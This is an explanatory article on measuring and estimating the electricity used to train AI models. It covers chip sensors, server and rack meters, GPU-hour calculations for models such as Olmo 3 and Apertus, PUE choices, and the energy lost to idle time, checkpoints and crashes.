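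The software tool was CodeCarbon, which many researchers use to estimate emissions. It adds together NVML readings for the GPUs, RAPL readings for the processors, and an assumed 3 W for every 8 GB of memory. On this server it underestimated energy by up to 10.3%.

The error was fairly small partly because two larger mistakes happened to nearly cancel out. CodeCarbon assumed that the server's 2,000 GB of memory drew 750 W, when it drew about 12 W. It also left out the roughly 800 W that went to fans, power-supply losses and anything else that NVML and RAPL don't cover. On a similar server with 500 GB, CodeCarbon would add only 188 W for memory, and its total could be several hundred watts too low.

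Kocher and colleagues suggest measuring the power draw of the rest of the server once and using that number in place of the memory assumption. The largest error fell to 8.9% with the value from an idle server and to 6.6% with the value from a busy one. They also set CodeCarbon to take a reading every 0.1 seconds instead of the default 15 seconds, which is longer than most of the epochs in their test.

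### The server and the rack

Most modern servers contain a management controller, a separate computer that administrators use to monitor the machine and restart it remotely. Many of these controllers report the power of the whole node, including fans and network cards, through the standard interfaces IPMI and Redfish. Reading them takes no processor time away from the training job. Kocher and colleagues put the usual interval between readings at about five minutes, which is adequate for a steady load but far too long to measure a short one.

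A server's power supplies lose some electricity when they convert the building's alternating current (AC) to the direct current (DC) its components use. A meter on the AC side includes this loss, so it reads higher than a meter on the DC side. The *MLPerf® Training V4.0* page from Firmus, a data-centre company, gives both readings for fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model on one eight-GPU node. The AC reading was 12.13 megajoules (3.37 kWh) and the DC reading was 11.77 megajoules, a difference of 3%.

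Rack power units measure the AC power drawn by everything plugged into them, which may be one server or many. At Brookhaven, Latif and colleagues used one to record the power draw of an eight-GPU H100 node once a minute. The rack's cooling door was plugged into a different unit, so the readings covered only the node.

| Work | Median power | Duration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (idle) | 1.86 kW | – | – |
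| Image classifier, batches of 512 | 4.68 kW | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh |
| Image classifier, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 kW | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh |
| 13-billion-parameter language model | 7.92 kW | 8 hours | 62 kWh |
| Stress test of GPUs and processors | 8.43 kW | 1.3 hours | 10.5 kWh |

The node's power draw peaked at about 8.4 kW while training the language model, against a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. The stress test, which loads every chip as heavily as possible, drew barely more than the 8.4 kW peak. The rating therefore appears to include a margin that no ordinary job would use, at least on this configuration.

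Individual chips come much closer to their ratings than the Brookhaven server, which reached only 83% of its own. At the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, pushed H100s rated at 700 W to an average peak of 696 W. A chip can thus reach its TDP in practice.

The two sets of idle readings also show how much a chip-level measurement leaves out. In Colorado, the H100s drew 72.5 W each and the processors 64 W each. Eight such GPUs and two such processors would draw about 710 W, but the Brookhaven node drew 1,860 W. The comparison is rough because the processors were different models, but more than half of the node's idle power seems to have gone to fans, memory, network cards and conversion losses.

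The two image-classifier runs each made 200 passes through the same data and differ only in batch size, the number of images the model processes before each update. The larger batches kept the GPUs busier and raised the node's power by a third, but the run finished in a fifth of the time and used about a quarter of the energy. Judging by power alone would therefore make the less efficient run look better. The comparison doesn't control for the quality of the finished model, though, and larger batches sometimes need more passes to reach the same quality.

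### Measuring one node and multiplying

A developer that can't record the power use of every node can record one node and multiply by the number of nodes. The Allen Institute for AI did this for its earlier OLMo models. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, also lets submitters measure part of a machine and extrapolate at the two lower levels of rigour in its power rules. Even the lowest level requires a figure for the network, and the highest requires a measurement of the whole system.

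The method works well when all the nodes do the same work at the same time, as they do for most of pretraining. Vercellino and colleagues recorded GPU and processor power ten times a second while fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model on 2 to 16 nodes and training an image generator on 1 to 16 nodes. In both cases average power rose in proportion to the number of nodes, so the average power per node in a small job would have predicted the power of a larger job fairly accurately.

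It would not have predicted the energy, because running time depends on the number of nodes in less obvious ways. Fine-tuning took 5,152 seconds on 2 nodes and 1,798 seconds on 16. The larger job ran on eight times as many machines for about a third of the time, so it used roughly 2.8 times the energy. The extra nodes increased the total batch size, and the model needed 2.6 passes through the data instead of 0.9. The image generator used slightly less energy as nodes were added, mainly because the larger jobs paused less often to evaluate the model.

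*MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for fine-tuning the same language model. Using 64 times as many chips cut the time by 93% but raised the energy by a factor of 3.8. A power reading from one node is therefore useful only with the node-hours of the actual run.

Measurements at the node also miss network equipment outside it. Firmus measured an average of 6.7 kW on the DC side for its single-node run. Dividing the energy of its eight-node run by the time and the number of nodes gives 7.9 kW per node. Multiplying the single-node figure by eight would therefore have underestimated the power of the eight-node run by about 14%. Network switches probably explain part of the difference, and the two runs may also have loaded the GPUs differently.

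Estimating a cluster's energy use from a single node is least reliable when nodes have different jobs. In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, for example, one group of GPUs generated answers and another updated the model, so measuring a node from either group alone would have given a badly wrong total. Measuring one node from each group and weighting the results by group size would be much more accurate.

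When the Colorado team trained the image generator on 16 nodes, total power swung between about 12 kW and 48 kW, particularly during evaluation, when bursts of image generation alternated with quieter periods. A few minutes of readings could miss the evaluation entirely, so it is safer to record the chosen node for the whole run. Any bias in that node's sensors carries over to the total, whereas readings from hundreds of nodes would probably average some of it out. Recording several nodes, ideally in different racks, takes little extra work and shows how much they vary.

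### Cluster and building meters

A cluster meter also measures the power drawn by switches and storage, which node readings leave out. During BLOOM's training, the switches, storage and cooling drew 27 kW of the cluster's 200 kW total.

Cluster and building meters are often more accurate than the sensors on chips, particularly if the utility uses them for billing. Normally, though, only the operator can read them. A developer that rents machines from a cloud provider may be able to read only the GPU sensors, and the provider may be unwilling to reveal even how its network is laid out. Readings every 15 minutes also miss short changes in power, although a meter that adds up energy continuously still gives the right total for each interval.

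Researchers without a building meter can try to estimate a data centre's power use from chip measurements. Vercellino and colleagues used their recordings to simulate a year at a data centre rated at 10 MW, running a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs. Even with every node busy, simulated power peaked at about 7.3 MW, because none of the jobs kept the chips near their maximum power for long.

That 73% is a prediction, since nobody compared it with a meter on a real building. The simulated 10 MW includes only the rated power of GPUs and processors, in about 2,840 nodes of 3.52 kW each, and leaves out fans, memory, switches and cooling. The study is good evidence that facilities designed around chip ratings have power to spare, but its totals do not estimate what such a building would draw from the grid.

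### Matching readings to a training run

A meter reading includes the time and place of the measurement, but not the job that was running. To calculate the energy used by a training run, you have to match the readings with the scheduler's records, which list the nodes each job used and when it started and finished.

Suppose a job ran on 64 nodes for three weeks and the cluster recorded each node's power every minute. The developer selects those nodes' readings from the start of the job to its end, converts each node's readings to energy and adds up the results. The scheduler's clock and the meters' clocks need to agree, but an error of one minute at each end changes the length of a three-week run by less than 0.01%. For a 29-minute run like the one Firmus measured, the same error would change the length by 7%.

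If one meter covers several nodes, trimming its reading to the job's run time isolates the job's energy only when all of those nodes belong to the job. Otherwise the reading includes energy used by other jobs, and the developer needs an allocation rule to divide it among them.

Even a perfect match links electricity to a job, not to a model. The scheduler usually has no record of what a job trained or whether the result went into the released version. A run that crashes and restarts may appear as several jobs on different nodes. Developers therefore need their own list of which jobs belong to which model, which is much easier to keep during training than to reconstruct from job names a year later.

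The industry consortium MLCommons has rules for this kind of matching in MLPerf, its set of benchmarks in which companies train the same models to the same quality. According to Tschand and colleagues, companies measure each node with its own monitoring system, such as IPMI or Redfish, or with a rack power unit if every node on it is taking part. They can estimate the power of network switches they can't measure, but must explain how, and must document the accuracy of their instruments. MLPerf's software then selects the power readings between the start and stop times in the training log, calculates the energy of each node and adds everything up.

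MLPerf's rules leave out storage servers, data preparation and the building's cooling. They also don't apply a PUE, because MLPerf is meant to compare machines, not buildings, and because its reviewers would struggle to check every company's PUE. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but they make an MLPerf result lower than the facility energy of the same run. The rules also favour liquid-cooled machines, because a server's fans count towards its total and the building's pumps and chillers don't. Tschand and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet found a fair way to include cooling.

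Few companies have used the rules for training. Tschand and colleagues analysed 12 training results and more than 1,800 for inference (running finished models). For the June 2025 round, MLCommons (2025) announced 201 performance results from 20 organisations, but only Lenovo included power measurements. Genkina pointed out in *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that this left nothing to compare them with.

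## Estimating energy from GPU-hours

A developer without power readings can still estimate a run's energy from its GPU-hours. Most of the work lies in accounting for what the GPU-hours leave out. There are five steps:

1. Count the GPU-hours inside the counting boundary, including crashed attempts and restarts if the boundary covers them.
2. Choose an average wattage per GPU. Readings from the run itself are best, followed by readings from similar work on the same chip. Rated power is a last resort.
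3. Add the rest of the server, the network and the storage, usually by multiplying by a factor.
4. Multiply by the building's PUE.
5. Repeat the calculation with low and high values for each assumed number, and report the range.

The first four steps amount to one multiplication:

Facility energy ≈ GPU-hours × watts per GPU × factor for other computing equipment × PUE

### Olmo 3, step by step

Morrison and colleagues used this method for Olmo 3, with the advantage that they could read the GPUs' sensors. The table shows the calculation for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model. They published the GPU-hours and the final total, and dividing the total by the two factors gives the rows in between.

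| Step | Calculation | Result | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time | – | 1,050,287 GPU-hours | The team's records |
| GPU energy | × 649 W | 681 MWh | GPU sensors |
| All computing equipment | × 1.74 | 1,186 MWh | General estimate from Epoch AI |
| Whole facility | × 1.2 | 1,423 MWh | The company hosting the cluster |

Using the H100's rated power would have overstated GPU energy by only about 8%, so rated power is a decent substitute for measured power in a well-run pretraining job.

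The two factors, which the team did not measure, account for just over half of the total, so they matter more than the accuracy of the sensors. A 5% sensor error would change the total by about 70 MWh, while using 1.5 instead of 1.74 for one of the factors would change it by almost 200 MWh.

### Which hours to count

The GPU-hour count accounts for the largest discrepancy in the published figures for the Swiss Apertus models. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that the main pretraining run of the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took around 6 million GPU-hours. They assumed that each GH200 module, GPU and CPU together, drew 560 W. Multiplying the two gives about 3.4 GWh, but their published estimate is 5 GWh.

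The 5 GWh figure matches a different count of GPU-hours. The team estimated that training would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs once the system was running properly. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, or 4.95 GWh at 560 W per GPU.

Neither number reflects the actual run. The 6 million GPU-hours exclude time lost to failures, downtime, model loading and slow performance early on. At full scale, the system processed 723 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take about 5.8 million GPU-hours, or 59 days on 4,096 GPUs, so 6 million is close to the minimum the training needed. The 90-day estimate allows 50% more time for interruptions, but it is for a future run on a system that already works. The actual run took several months on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs, while engineers were still fixing drivers, storage and network software. It almost certainly used more than 3.4 GWh,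 but it may have used either more or less than 5 GWh.

For the next version, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of nodes and total running time for each phase of further pretraining, which makes the GPU-hour count easy to check. The three main stages of the 70-billion-parameter model ran for 734 hours on 512 nodes of four GPUs each, or 1.50 million GPU-hours. The equivalent stages of the 8-billion-parameter model add 225,000, and training both models on longer texts adds about 320,000. The total is the roughly 2 million GPU-hours behind the published 1.1 GWh.

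These running times include start-up, saving and loading checkpoints (copies of the model's state), and stalls before failures. An outsider without the log might instead divide the number of tokens by the published training speed. For the 70-billion-parameter model's three main stages, that gives about 1.0 million GPU-hours, which is a third too low because the published speeds are for periods when training ran smoothly. An estimate made this way needs an allowance for interruptions.

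Even with those interruptions included, the logged pretraining accounts for less than a quarter of the 9 million GPU-hours allocated to the project.

Xu and colleagues compare the 1.1 GWh for their training with 5 GWh for the first Apertus model, and describe both figures as measured GPU-hours multiplied by 560 W. For the first model, however, that calculation gives 3.4 GWh. The original pretraining therefore took about three times as much energy as the later training, rather than the four and a half times implied by the 5 GWh figure.

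### Choosing the watts per GPU

One wattage can serve for a whole pretraining run, but not for everything that follows. The Olmo 3 data show how much average GPU power varies between stages:

| Stage | Average power per GPU |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 620–649 W |
| Mid-training | 498–668 W |
| Training on longer texts | 348–541 W |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 560–660 W |
| Direct preference optimization | 272–361 W |
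| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | About 600 W |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 130–220 W |

Morrison and colleagues report most of these ranges directly. The ranges for mid-training and longer texts are calculated from their published energy and GPU-hours. The 600 W figure for generating answers is an estimate, even though generation used most of the energy in the Think models' post-training.

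In the first three rows, the lower value is for the 7-billion-parameter model and the higher for the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model apparently kept its GPUs less busy, particularly on longer texts. The GPUs that updated the model during reinforcement learning drew so little power because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers to train on. Assuming they drew their rated 700 W would overstate their energy use by a factor of three to five.

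Average power also depends on how engineers set up the job. Zhang, Strati and Klimovic (2026), in *Characterizing Energy and Performance for Distributed Training of Large Language Models*, trained two small language models on 32 GH200 GPUs, dividing the work among the GPUs in different ways. With no program running, each GPU drew about 96 W. The faster arrangements generally drew more power but used less energy, because each training step finished sooner.

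Power varied less than the time per step, so an estimate based on a correct count of GPU-hours would capture most of the difference in energy between arrangements.

Clock speed is harder to allow for. When Zhang and colleagues lowered an A100's clock speed from 1,410 to 240 megahertz, power fell throughout, but energy per training step fell at first and then rose because the longer steps outweighed the lower power. Assuming a typical A100 wattage will therefore overestimate the energy of a run at reduced clock speed, even if the GPU-hours are exactly right. Power caps have a similar effect. The Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus, for example, limits each module to 660 W, so a higher rated power would be the wrong starting point for an estimate.

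### Predicting GPU power from training speed

A developer may know how fast a model trained without knowing how much power the GPUs drew. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is a common way to express training speed as a fraction of what the chip could theoretically do:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second

"Operations" here are the additions and multiplications that training requires. An ordinary language model needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text.

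Excluding that extra amount, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over its GPU-hours, that is about 305 trillion operations per second on each GPU, or 31% of an H100's peak of 989 trillion. The GPUs drew 93% of their rated power, so multiplying rated power by the 31% MFU would give only about a third of the actual wattage. Estimating power from MFU requires first measuring how the two are related on that type of chip.

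Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, did this for six types of GPU, in almost 3,000 short training runs. They varied the model, the number format (how many bits represent each number), the batch size and the length of the text. For each type of GPU, they then fitted a straight line:

GPU power ≈ starting power + slope × MFU

On the A100, for example, each extra percentage point of MFU added about 4.5 W. Fitting one line per type of GPU gave average prediction errors of 3.5% to 13.7%. Fitting a separate line for each combination of GPU, number format and batch size reduced the average error to about 1%.

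The figure of about 10% is a better guide to the method's accuracy. Most of the separate lines were fitted to only six points, from three models at two text lengths. Text length made no measurable difference, so there are effectively three points, and a line fitted to three points will often pass close to all of them. Enskat and Wiesner also calculated the 1% from the same runs they had used to fit the lines, so it doesn't show how well the lines would predict the power of a new model.

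The single line underestimates power when a GPU spends most of its time moving data instead of calculating. At a batch size of 1, the A100 reached an MFU of only 0.4% but still drew 189 W, compared with 307 W at a batch size of 128. On the data-centre cards, predictions for the smallest batches were 70 to 120 W too low.

Production training rarely uses such small batches, but it does involve delays while GPUs wait for one another and exchange data. The tests didn't capture these delays because every run used a single GPU. They also didn't include the H100. For now, the method is better suited to a developer who can calibrate it on a few of their own machines than to an outsider who has only a published training speed.

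### Adding the rest of the server

Measurements of H100 servers can be used to test the factor of 1.74. Multiplying 649 W per GPU by 1.74 gives about 9.0 kW for every eight GPUs. Newkirk and colleagues report averages of 7.67 kW per server for training GPT-3 on 64 eight-GPU servers, and 7.79 kW for training a 13-billion-parameter model on one server. Even the Brookhaven stress test reached only 8.4 kW.

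Those readings cover whole servers, so the GPUs' share has to be inferred. If the GPUs drew 649 W each, as in Olmo 3's pretraining, the whole server drew about 1.5 times as much as its GPUs. If they drew their full 700 W, the ratio falls to about 1.4. The GPUs would have had to average only about 550 W for the servers' other components alone to account for the ratio of 1.74.

The factor of 1.74 is also meant to include equipment outside the servers. On the Olmo 3 cluster, it would leave 1.2 to 1.4 kW per server for switches, storage and other machines. That seems high, especially since the 7.67 kW for GPT-3 already includes a share of the network's power. A cluster with a lot of storage might need that much, but a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 looks like a better starting point for H100 pretraining. With a factor of 1.5, the Olmo 3 run comes to about 1,230 MWh, 14% below the published estimate.

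Some developers use much lower values. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026), a study of very small language models on a Barcelona supercomputer, assumes 600 W per H100, 30% extra for the rest of the server and the network, and a PUE of 1.08. Its 2,020 GPU-hours come to 1.7 MWh. The 30% allowance would be too low for the Brookhaven server even with its GPUs at full rated power, although the Barcelona servers may be more efficient. Models that small may not keep an H100 busy enough to draw 600 W, so overestimating GPU power could partly offset underestimating the rest.

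Applying all three Barcelona values to Olmo 3's GPU-hours gives 885 MWh instead of 1,423 MWh. Both sets of assumptions look reasonable, and a reader who saw only the totals could not tell how much of the difference came from the training rather than the assumptions.

### Why one factor does not suit every stage

A server's memory, fans and network cards use a good deal of power even when its GPUs are waiting. Multiplying GPU power by a single factor to account for the rest of the server wrongly assumes that the two rise and fall in proportion.

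During the reinforcement learning stage of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the GPUs that updated the model averaged about 129 W each, or 1.03 kW for eight. Multiplying by 1.74 gives an estimate of 1.79 kW for the server and its share of the network and storage. But the Brookhaven server drew 1.86 kW with nothing running, which is more than this estimate for a working server.

A fixed amount plus a proportional amount works better. The idle Brookhaven server drew 1.86 kW, of which its GPUs probably accounted for about 0.58 kW, going by the idle H100s in Colorado. While training the language model it drew 7.79 kW, of which the GPUs would have drawn 5.19 kW at Olmo 3's pretraining average. A straight line through those two points gives:

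Server power ≈ 1.1 kW + 1.29 × total GPU power

This rule is rough because it combines readings from different machines, and it leaves out the network and storage. For the GPUs updating the Instruct model, it gives 2.4 kW per server, a third more than the multiplication does.

The correction would barely change the project's total. All the updating during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, including development, took about 503,000 GPU-hours. If those GPUs averaged 200 W, the rule would add roughly 30 MWh to a total of more than 10 GWh.

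Comparisons between stages change much more. Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating answers for the Instruct model took 4.7 times as much energy as updating it. With the fixed amount included, the ratio falls to about 3. Generation still uses most of the energy, but developers could save more on the waiting GPUs than they would expect from the published ratio.

### A model of the whole server

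Another approach skips the GPUs' wattage and estimates the power of the whole server directly. Newkirk and colleagues combined the Brookhaven readings with published benchmark results from other H100 servers and looked for a formula that would predict average power. They found that even demanding training jobs averaged no more than about 76% of the server's rated 10.2 kW. Their preferred formula for language models is:

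Server power = 1.86 kW + 6.89 kW × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))

Here x is the number of operations each server performs in one training step. The idle power is 1.86 kW, and the remaining term rises quickly and then levels off as x increases. For image classifiers, 6.28 kW replaces 6.89 kW.

On the jobs used to fit the formula, the energy estimates were off by 11.4% on average, less than half the error from using chip or server ratings. On four other jobs the average error was about 5%, which is encouraging but comes from a small sample. The researchers left the one job that loaded its GPUs lightly out of the fit, so the formula is suited to estimating energy for busy servers.

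The formula gives nearly the same answer for any large language model. Raising x a hundredfold, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹, changes the prediction from about 7.2 kW to 7.3 kW. Someone estimating a large pretraining run on similar H100 servers could skip the formula and use 7.3 kW. That may be slightly low, since the two large language-model jobs described above averaged 7.67 and 7.79 kW.

The formula also can't account for time GPUs spend waiting, because x counts operations per step, not per second. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model took the same number of operations per server per step on 8 servers as on 64, so the formula gives the same power for both, but the measured averages were 7.73 kW with 8 servers and 5.91 kW with 64. The larger job lasted only about two minutes, and start-up probably took much of that time, so the gap would be smaller in a longer run. The formula would still be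 a poor choice for reinforcement learning, where GPUs can wait for most of a run that lasts days.

For Olmo 3's pretraining, dividing the GPU-hours by eight GPUs per server gives 131,286 server-hours. At 7.3 kW each, the servers would use 958 MWh, and a PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 1,150 MWh. That is 19% less than the published 1,423 MWh, partly because the published estimate's factor of 1.74 allows for more equipment outside the servers.

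### Choosing a PUE

The best PUE to use is the operator's figure for the same building and period as the training run. A developer who can't get that figure has to use one from elsewhere, and the choice can affect the estimate as much as any other input. Raising the PUE from 1.1 to 1.6 increases the total by 45%.

Osváth, Molnár and colleagues (2026) had to choose a PUE when they estimated the energy used to train several Hungarian language models in *Made in Hungary*. They found no official PUE for Komondor, the supercomputer that trained one of the models, Racka-4B. They considered 1.6, the reported average for European data centres, but chose 1.1 because Komondor ranks well on the Green500 list of energy-efficient supercomputers.

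The Green500 ranks computers by how much calculation they do per watt. An efficient computer can sit in a building with an inefficient cooling system, and replacing its processors with more efficient ones would improve its ranking without improving the PUE. Komondor's ranking is therefore weak evidence for a PUE of 1.1, though that figure may well be right.

Osváth and colleagues also checked their choice against the emissions that Racka's developers reported. They multiplied the GPU-hours by the A100's rated 400 W and by a PUE of 1.1 to get 8.08 MWh. At 154 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, that gives 1,245 kg, within 3.5% of the reported 1,290 kg. A PUE of 1.6 would give about 1,810 kg, 40% above the reported figure, though they put the excess at about 30%.

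The close match doesn't establish the PUE, because other combinations of numbers fit just as well. A PUE of 1.6 and an average of 285 W per GPU would also give 1,290 kg. The calculation also leaves out the rest of the server, and including it with a PUE of 1.1 would give a result that no longer matches. Racka's developers didn't explain how they calculated their figure, and the match may mean only that they used a similar shortcut.

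The same PUE of 1.1 is harder to defend for the PULI models in the study, which the Hungarian research centre trained on its own servers. A small institution's server room could easily have a PUE closer to the European average than to that of an efficient supercomputing centre. For PULI Trio-Q, using 1.6 instead would raise the estimate from 3.9 to 5.7 MWh.

Estimators can also easily count part of the building's overhead twice. Newkirk and colleagues, for example, estimate that a 90-day run on 20,000 H100s uses 49 GWh. They assume 7.3 kW per server and a PUE of 1.1, then add about 10% for power conversion and switching. But PUE already includes conversion losses, under both their own definition and the usual one. Without the extra 10%, the total would be about 43 GWh.

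### Stating a range

A single total doesn't show how many of its inputs were guesses, so it helps to repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values. For Olmo 3's pretraining, the sensors could be off by 5% in either direction, and the factor for other computing equipment is probably between 1.5 and 1.74. With the host's PUE held at 1.2, the total is between about 1,170 and 1,490 MWh. The published 1,423 MWh is in the upper part of that range.

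An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and the type of chip would have to allow for more uncertainty. Assuming 7.3 to 9.0 kW for every eight GPUs, including the other computing equipment, and a PUE of 1.1 to 1.6, the range would be about 1,050 to 1,900 MWh. The lower limit combines the two lowest values and the upper limit combines the two highest, so the true figure is more likely to be somewhere in the middle than near either end. The range is not a statistical confidence interval.

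Learning that the PUE was 1.2 would narrow the outsider's range to about 1,150 to 1,420 MWh, cutting its width by more than two-thirds. The PUE is probably the best single figure to request from the developer or the data centre.

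## What idle time, queues and failed jobs add or remove

The estimates above treat nearly every GPU-hour as an hour of training. On a real cluster, some of those hours go to loading data, waiting for storage or repeating work after a crash, so energy estimated from a GPU-hour log can differ greatly from what a meter records.

GPU-hour counts are confusing partly because a developer could truthfully report any of three figures as the GPU-hours used for training. Allocated hours are the time for which the scheduler reserves GPUs. Running hours are the time the training program spends executing steps, and productive hours are the part of that time that advances the finished model. If a crash wipes out an hour of steps, that hour counts as running but not productive.

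Engineers often track a related ratio. *LayerCheck* (2026), a paper on saving a model's state during training, uses the effective training time ratio:

ETTR = training time ÷ (training time + checkpointing time + recovery time)

ETTR covers only the time a job is under way, so it leaves out the hours when nodes sit reserved before the job starts or after it ends. A job with an ETTR of 95% can therefore belong to a reservation with a much lower share of productive hours.

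| Stage | What a cluster meter records | What the job's GPU-hour log records |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue | Nothing for the job; idle power for nodes held or emptied for it | Nothing |
| Loading the program and data | Much less than working power | Every hour |
| Training | Working power | Every hour |
| Saving a checkpoint | A short drop | Every hour |
| Stalling | Reduced power, but more than in deep idle | Every hour |
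| Down after a crash | Idle power | Every hour if the job keeps its nodes, otherwise nothing |
| Repeating lost steps | Working power | Every hour |
| After an early finish | Idle power until another job starts | Nothing |
| Nodes switched off | Almost nothing | Nothing, unless the log counts the whole reservation |

### Before the job starts

A queued job is only an entry in the scheduler's list and uses no electricity, but the nodes it is waiting for may use a good deal. *BFTrainer* (Liu, Papka and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a supercomputer that is running a job on 20% of its nodes when the next job in line needs 90%. The large job can't start, so 80% of the machine sits idle until the small one finishes. Schedulers reduce this idle time by backfilling, or moving a later job forward if it can finish without delaying the large one, but there isn't always a job of the right size.

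In scheduler logs from 2019 and early 2021 for three US supercomputers, an average of 11.1% of the nodes on Summit, 12.5% on Theta and 10.3% on Mira stayed idle even after backfilling. These machines gave priority to very large scientific jobs, so a cluster that trains one model for months would probably leave fewer nodes idle, though a research cluster with a mix of large and small jobs might not.

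Scheduling waste includes the energy used by machines that do no training because they are reserved, waiting or being emptied for a large job. Their share of the electricity is smaller than their share of the hours, because idle machines draw less power. The H100 server at Brookhaven drew about a quarter as much power when idle as when training a language model. At that ratio, if 11% of a cluster's nodes were idle, they would use about 3% of its servers' electricity. A cluster meter includes that 3%, but no job's log does, so someone has to decide which projects to attribute it to.

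Developers also keep some nodes idle on purpose. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the cluster that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter language model, in the second half of 2025. The cluster had 63 nodes of eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each. Training used 60 of them, and the other three were spares to replace any that failed. The spares made up almost 5% of the GPUs, and a log that lists only the training job's nodes would omit them.

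### Loading and checkpoints

A job accumulates GPU-hours as soon as it has its nodes, even though the GPUs may have little to do. On the Solar Open cluster, loading the saved model and the training data took 33 minutes on average, or about 264 GPU-hours each time. An early data-loading fault had stretched start-up to more than eight hours. Larger jobs also need time to set up communication between GPUs. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts this at up to 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs, or as much as 570 GPU-hours before the first training step.

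Training pauses regularly to save a checkpoint. Morrison and colleagues measured GPU power on one node of H100s while training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Each GPU averaged over 600 W (more than 85% of its rated power) during training and just over 100 W (about 15%) while the node saved a checkpoint.

How much these power drops change the total depends on how long the pauses last. On the Solar Open cluster, a save took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds and saves were 1.4 to 3.3 hours apart, so saving took less than 1% of the time and ignoring the drops would barely affect an estimate. If a run spent 5% of its time saving at 100 W, its average GPU power would be about 4% lower than an estimate based on 600 W throughout. The OLMo team has since made its checkpoints faster.

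### GPUs that wait with a program loaded

A GPU draws its lowest normal power in deep idle, when no program is loaded, and much more in execution-idle, when a program is loaded but the GPU is doing almost nothing. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured both states on a university cluster for 31 days in February and March 2026. The study recorded the power and activity of 756 GPUs every second and matched the readings to the scheduler's records.

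They counted a GPU as execution-idle if its computing and memory activity stayed below 5% and its data traffic below 1 gigabyte per second, for at least five seconds. For jobs lasting two hours or more, the results were as follows:

| State | Share of GPU time | Share of GPU energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep idle | 24% | 7% |
| Execution-idle | 15% | 10% |
| Active | 61% | 83% |

The deep-idle time in this table belongs to jobs that already had their GPUs. Some were still downloading a model or preparing data on CPUs. Execution-idle took less time than deep idle but used more energy.

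The GPUs used 74,491 kWh in total, of which 93% went to users' jobs. That total is 41.6% of the roughly 179,000 kWh they would have used at their rated power for the whole month. Multiplying the cluster's available GPU-hours by TDP would therefore have overstated GPU energy by a factor of 2.4.

Training jobs idled less than the cluster as a whole. Leaving out deep idle, they spent 13% of their time and 6% of their energy in execution-idle. Programs that answer users' requests spent 61% of their time and 48% of their energy in that state, because they must stay loaded between requests. The training shares imply that a GPU in execution-idle drew a little over 40% as much power as a working one. Assuming working power for every hour after the program loads would therefore overstate the GPU energy of these training jobs by about 8%.

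On an L40S, a type of GPU that was common on the cluster, power stayed around 110 W during ten-second pauses in a program and fell to about 35 W only when the program ended. Power and clock speed stayed high even when Lei and colleagues extended a pause to 2,048 seconds, or 34 minutes. They suspect that the GPU's power management keeps the clock fast so that work can resume quickly. When they forced the processor and memory clocks down during pauses, power fell to the deep-idle level. But they tested this on a program answering requests, whose slowest responses took more than twice as long, so it is hard to tell how it would affect a training job.

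The 6% depends partly on the five-second cutoff. Across all jobs, execution-idle time accounted for 10.7% of energy with that cutoff, 13.9% with a one-second cutoff and 8% with a ten-second cutoff. The readings cover only GPU boards, and stalls probably account for a larger share of a whole server's energy.

The 6% figure is a poor guide to large pretraining runs, though. Only 32 of the 756 GPUs were H100s or B200s, and Lei and colleagues identified training jobs by keywords in their records. GPU utilization stayed above 99% during stable training on the Solar Open cluster, but the GPUs that updated Olmo 3 during reinforcement learning waited about 75% of the time. For developers who have activity readings, using them is better than applying 6% to everything.

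### Crashes and repeated steps

The GPUs in a large job depend on one another's results at every step, so one failure usually stops all of them. The stop may take a while to detect. NVIDIA's communication library waits ten minutes by default before it times out on an unresponsive GPU, according to *FFTrainer*. The system then has to find a replacement node, reload the last checkpoint and repeat every step since then. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, counts the repeated steps as wasted work, even though the GPUs run them like any others.

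A failure is equally likely to come early or late in the gap between checkpoints, so on average it costs half the gap:

Repeated GPU-hours ≈ failures × GPUs in the job × time between checkpoints ÷ 2

*Checkmate* (2025) estimates the work repeated after failures for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 GPUs. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure would repeat 4,096 GPU-hours of work. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, so the repeated work would total about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or 8% of the time available on 16,384 GPUs. At roughly 1 kW per GPU, including its share of the server's power, that is 1.7 GWh. The true figure could be lower if Meta saved checkpoints more often than *Checkmate* assumes.

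Lablup measured the loss directly for the Solar Open training, which covered 1,294 hours in 24 runs. Of these runs, 23 ended abnormally, losing an average of 0.98 hours of progress each. The total loss was 22.6 hours, or 1.7% of training time.

More frequent checkpoints would have reduced the loss. A standard formula gives the interval that wastes the least time:

Best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

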